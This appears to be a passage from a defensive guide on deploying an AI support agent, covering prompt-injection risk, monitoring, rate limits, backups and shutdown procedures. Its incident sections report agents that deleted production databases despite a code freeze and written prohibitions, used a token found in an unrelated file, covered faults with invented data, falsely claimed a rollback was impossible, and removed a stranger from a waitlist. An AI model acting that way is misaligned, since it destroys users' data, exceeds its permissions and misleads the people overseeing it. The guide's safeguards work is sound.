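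Approval works only if the draft stays inside the firm until someone has read it. If the review screen loaded pictures automatically, as Copilot's did, private data could leave as soon as an employee opened the draft. The firm should display drafts as plain text and turn off automatic loading of pictures and link previews.

The risk rises with the canary release, when the model starts sending replies and changing real bookings by itself. The firm should then remove the model's access to the account lookup. If the firm instead removed only the booking tool or only the permission to send replies, the model could still leak private details through the other, either in a reply or by passing them to the scheduling plugin. Removing the lookup takes away the private data that either route could carry, except for anything in the ticket itself.

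The model can handle appointments without access to customer records. When a customer asks to move a visit to Thursday, the firm's booking tool can use the customer's login to find the visit. The tool gives the model only a list of free times, the model selects one that fits the request, and the tool reports whether the change succeeded. Ordinary software can then add the confirmed date to a standard reply. An impostor with a stolen login could still move the visit and learn the new date, but couldn't use the model to get the customer's order history.

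Under the Rule of Two, this leaves untrusted input (A) and the ability to change state or communicate externally (C), as long as the firm doesn't count the calendar as a sensitive system. The worst likely result is then a wasted trip or a delayed repair. A person should still handle urgent cases such as gas leaks.

For tickets that require account details, the model would still only draft replies, and staff would review them before sending. If 40% of the 2,000 daily tickets concerned only appointments, staff would have 1,200 drafts to read. At one minute each, that would take 20 hours a day, compared with 33 hours for all 2,000. The firm could save more time by letting the model keep its access to account details and send every reply, but then someone could write a ticket that persuades the model to disclose private data, and nobody would check the reply before it went out.

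## Detecting, stopping and undoing harm in live use

Even without the account lookup, the support firm's model can change real bookings, so it could damage the calendar without an attack and while staying within its permissions. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused harm with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security, and its count can't be used to estimate how often agents go wrong. The best-documented incidents of this kind had quite different causes.

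### The Replit deletion

Replit lets people build software by telling an agent what they want. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-company community SaaStr, was using it to build an app. According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to the app's database, and Lemkin had not realised that development work and live data shared it.

TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that on 17 July, before the deletion, Lemkin complained that the agent kept covering up faults with invented data and reports. Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze was only a written instruction, because Replit had no way to enforce it.

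After some database queries returned nothing, the agent ran commands that deleted the database, which held 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, said it had panicked. A firmer explanation is that development and production shared a database, since the agent could not have deleted live records from a separate development copy.

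The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data. SaaStr calls the claim a lie. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent lacked access to the company's internal documentation, so it may have lacked correct information about recovery. In either case, a user who believed the agent might have given up on data that still existed.

Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development from production, improve its rollback system and add a planning-only mode for the agent. According to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, each new app began with a clean production database, and developers had to move changes into it by hand. Replit's current documentation describes a more automatic process, in which Replit flags database changes that could remove data when a developer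 publishes an app, then waits for approval. Under the same documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy.

This would have prevented Lemkin's loss, but the agent can still affect production indirectly. If it deletes a table from the development database, publishing deletes that table from the live one too. Replit also warns that renaming a table loses its data if the developer doesn't confirm the new name when publishing. So a careless approval could destroy live records. The separation also took time to reach every app, and some copied apps on an older system shared a database with the original until June 2026.

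### Different causes in 2026

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database in nine seconds, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, so PocketOS already had some of the separation that Lemkin lacked. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent ran into a credential problem and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume. It had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked.

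The agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file. The founder, quoted by The Daily WTF, says PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete storage. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the view of Railway, which hosted the database. Railway offered narrower tokens, but its process didn't make clear which one to choose. Customers who deleted storage through Railway's website could reverse the deletion within 48 hours, while a deletion requested directly by a program took effect immediately.

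Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage and says that the request that deleted the database also wiped the backups. According to Abdelwahab, the backups only appeared to be unavailable, and Railway recovered all the data. Railway now applies its 48-hour delay to every deletion and also delays the deletion of backups.

A much smaller case was harder to undo. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited an ABC News report about an AI assistant and a gym's booking system. NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System, Books Slot* adds that the user was trying out OpenClaw with Claude. The agent booked a class months earlier than the gym allowed and, without being asked, removed another customer from a waiting list. The user told the agent to reverse the removal, but it couldn't. The Directorate calls this specification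 gaming, in which an agent achieves its objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intention.

| Case | What made the damage possible | What the agent damaged | What happened to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | One database for development and live use | Records on executives and companies | Lemkin recovered it |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token with access to the whole hosting account | The production database | The hosting company recovered it |
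| Gym, August 2026 | A booking system that accepted the change | Another customer's place on a waiting list | The agent could not restore it |

Separate databases would have protected Lemkin. PocketOS needed a token with narrower permissions, and the gym needed its booking system to block changes to another customer's place. Written prohibitions didn't stop the agent in either database case, and both times people recovered the data without relying on the agent.

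### Logs and alerts

The support firm already keeps its logs outside the sandbox, where the agent can't alter them. Each log entry for a booking should include the ticket number, the credential, the old appointment and the new one. Staff can then use the old appointment to reverse a change, even when the agent has no tool for doing so. A similar entry for the gym would have recorded the customer's original place on the waiting list.

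Staff also have to notice the harmful entries, which may look routine. PocketOS's token was valid, so Railway's system treated the deletion like any other authorised request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs, and alerts when an agent's stated intentions don't match its behaviour. The support firm could compare the number of visits the model reports moving with the number that changed in the calendar.

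Some alerts need no threshold. Each ticket gives access to one customer's account, so a single attempt to open a second account should alert staff immediately. Unusual reads warrant immediate alerts as much as unusual writes do, because a backup can restore a deleted record but can't make a leaked one private again.

Other alerts depend on normal volumes. If 800 tickets a day concern appointments and the firm is open for ten hours, the model makes about seven changes every five minutes. An alert at 20 changes in five minutes would leave room for busy periods. The firm would have to raise the threshold after a storm or a product recall, when many customers need visits at once.

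### Limits and delays

A rate limit slows the damage while people respond to an alert. The firm could allow the booking tool five changes a minute across all tickets and queue any further requests. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend using such limits to interrupt long-running tasks. For paid services, a daily spending limit could stop an agent stuck in a loop from sending thousands of text messages or repeatedly calling a rented model.

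These limits have to apply to the number of records affected as well as the number of requests. The PocketOS agent needed only one request to delete a whole database, so a limit of five requests a minute would not have stopped it. The support firm's booking tool should change one visit per request and offer no way to select several.

With delayed deletion, the system hides a record first and erases it later, which gives people time to notice a harmful deletion. For the support firm, the system could hold a cancelled visit's slot for an hour before another customer can take it. The agent's credentials must not let it shorten the delay.

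The delay also has to outlast the firm's quietest period. With a 48-hour delay, data deleted at six on a Friday evening would be gone by six on Sunday, before the office opens on Monday. Replit allows seven days to recover a removed production database, but this doesn't cover individual rows or tables, which need a separate form of recovery.

### Backups out of the agent's reach

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. In November 2026, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes when asked to renumber pages. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that the professor recovered the files only because Dropbox kept older versions where Claude couldn't reach them. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, relays a report that an agent deleted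 the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality show, which may not have been recovered.

Live copies in several places are not enough, because a deletion can spread to all of them. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud, with no AI agent involved, deleted the systems of a $124 billion Australian fund. Copies in another region did not prevent the loss, but the fund still had a backup with a different company. The support firm should likewise keep one copy under a separate account, with credentials that neither the agent nor its runtime ever receives.

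Backups can also be incomplete. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes an agent running Claude Opus 5 that mistook a production database for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data. If the support firm made one backup a day, it could lose up to 800 appointment changes. A continuous history avoids this. Replit's can restore a database to any second in a period that is, by default, the past seven days. The firm should also keep some older daily backups, in case a fault goes unnoticed for longer than that. It should practise restoring them, since a failed restore does much less harm in a rehearsal.

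### Estimating the exposure

The firm can estimate how many records a fault would affect before anyone stops it. Let W be the number of records the agent changes wrongly each minute, D the minutes until someone or something detects the problem, and R the further minutes until the agent's credentials stop working. Then

records affected = W × (D + R)

The inputs below are illustrative, not measured. They assume a calendar with 5,000 future visits and a fault that makes the agent move visits as fast as the booking tool allows.

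| Arrangement | W | D | R | Visits affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit and alert | 5 | 4 | 6 | 50 |
| Alert only | 60 | 1 | 6 | 420 |
| Rate limit only, with customers' complaints revealing the fault | 5 | 240 | 30 | 1,350 |
| Neither | 60 | 240 | 30 | All 5,000, after 83 minutes |

Real agents can work much faster. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an alleged incident in which Claude Code deleted about 28,000 files a minute. At that speed, an agent would delete the support firm's whole calendar in 11 seconds, before anyone could read an alert. Rate limits, delayed deletion and backups would matter far more than a quick response.

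If the model got one appointment in 100 wrong, it would make eight mistakes a day at its normal pace, or 56 a week, and never trigger the alert. Staff can find slow faults like this by checking a random sample of completed tickets, which is one reason to continue those checks after the canary release.

### Stopping everything the agent has started

The Australian Signals Directorate (July 2026) advised organisations to have a way to halt agents and, where necessary, reverse their actions. But stopping the model only prevents it from generating new text. Other systems may still accept its access tokens and run jobs already submitted. Suppose the scheduling plugin has placed 40 changes in its vendor's queue, and the vendor processes one a minute. If staff stop the model after five minutes, the remaining 35 changes will still go through.

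A full stop therefore has six steps:

1. Halt the process. Staff pause the microVMs instead of deleting them, because the contents of their memory may be useful evidence. They also stop the software that starts a new microVM for each ticket and turn off the automatic clean-up that would discard the paused ones.
2. Revoke the credentials. Staff cancel the agent's tokens and stop the service that issues them, or the next ticket will receive a new one. They also remove the plugin's key from the proxy and ask the vendor to cancel it.
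3. End tasks elsewhere. Staff cancel queued bookings, unsent messages and scheduled jobs, and look for other agents that this one has started.
4. Preserve the evidence. Staff copy the logs, the paused microVMs, the tickets involved and the damaged calendar to storage that the agent can't reach. They also record the release number.
5. Restore the data.
6. Return the component to an earlier stage, under the rules the firm set for its promotion gates.

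The first three steps are urgent and should happen at the same time if enough people are available. If only one person is on duty, the firm could give them a single switch that pauses the microVMs, stops new tokens and blocks the booking tool.

Revoking a credential may not end all access. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they accept a cancelled token until it expires. The support firm's booking tokens last five minutes, which limits this problem, but the plugin's key may last for months. Staff should also replace any other credential that the agent could have read. PocketOS's agent used a token from an unrelated file, and Microsoft's agent had saved login tokens for later.

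The remaining tasks can be hard to find. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that operators can't always see the secondary tasks and further agents that an agent starts. They recommend keeping a registry of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any unlisted agents. The support firm has only a few agents, so it could make this comparison by hand during an incident.

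Restoring data can destroy evidence of the damage. On Replit, restoring a production database to an earlier moment replaces the live data, and the user can then go further back but not forward again. Before restoring, staff should therefore copy the damaged database and then use the read-only view of its history to find the last moment before the damage.

Revoking access can also interfere with this search. Replit warns that earlier history may no longer be viewable after the database's own credentials are changed. If the agent had only its own token, staff can cancel that token and leave the database's credentials unchanged, unless the agent could have seen those credentials too. In that case, staff have to change them even if they lose access to the history. The firm should find out in advance whether its backup service has a similar limitation.

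How to restore the data depends on the extent of the damage. Suppose the agent moved 50 visits between 10:00 and 10:10, and staff are ready to repair the calendar at 14:30. Restoring all of it to 10:00 would also discard the genuine changes made since then, about 360 at the normal rate. Staff should instead reverse the 50 changes individually from the log, after checking whether any of those customers has rebooked. If the agent had deleted the whole calendar, a full restore would be better, and staff could then re-enter later bookings from the log. In either case, they may have to contact customers, because repairing the calendar doesn't withdraw confirmations already sent.

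Before the agent handles live tickets again, the firm should add the incident to its test set and issue new credentials. It should also replace the illustrative values of D and R with the times it recorded during the incident.
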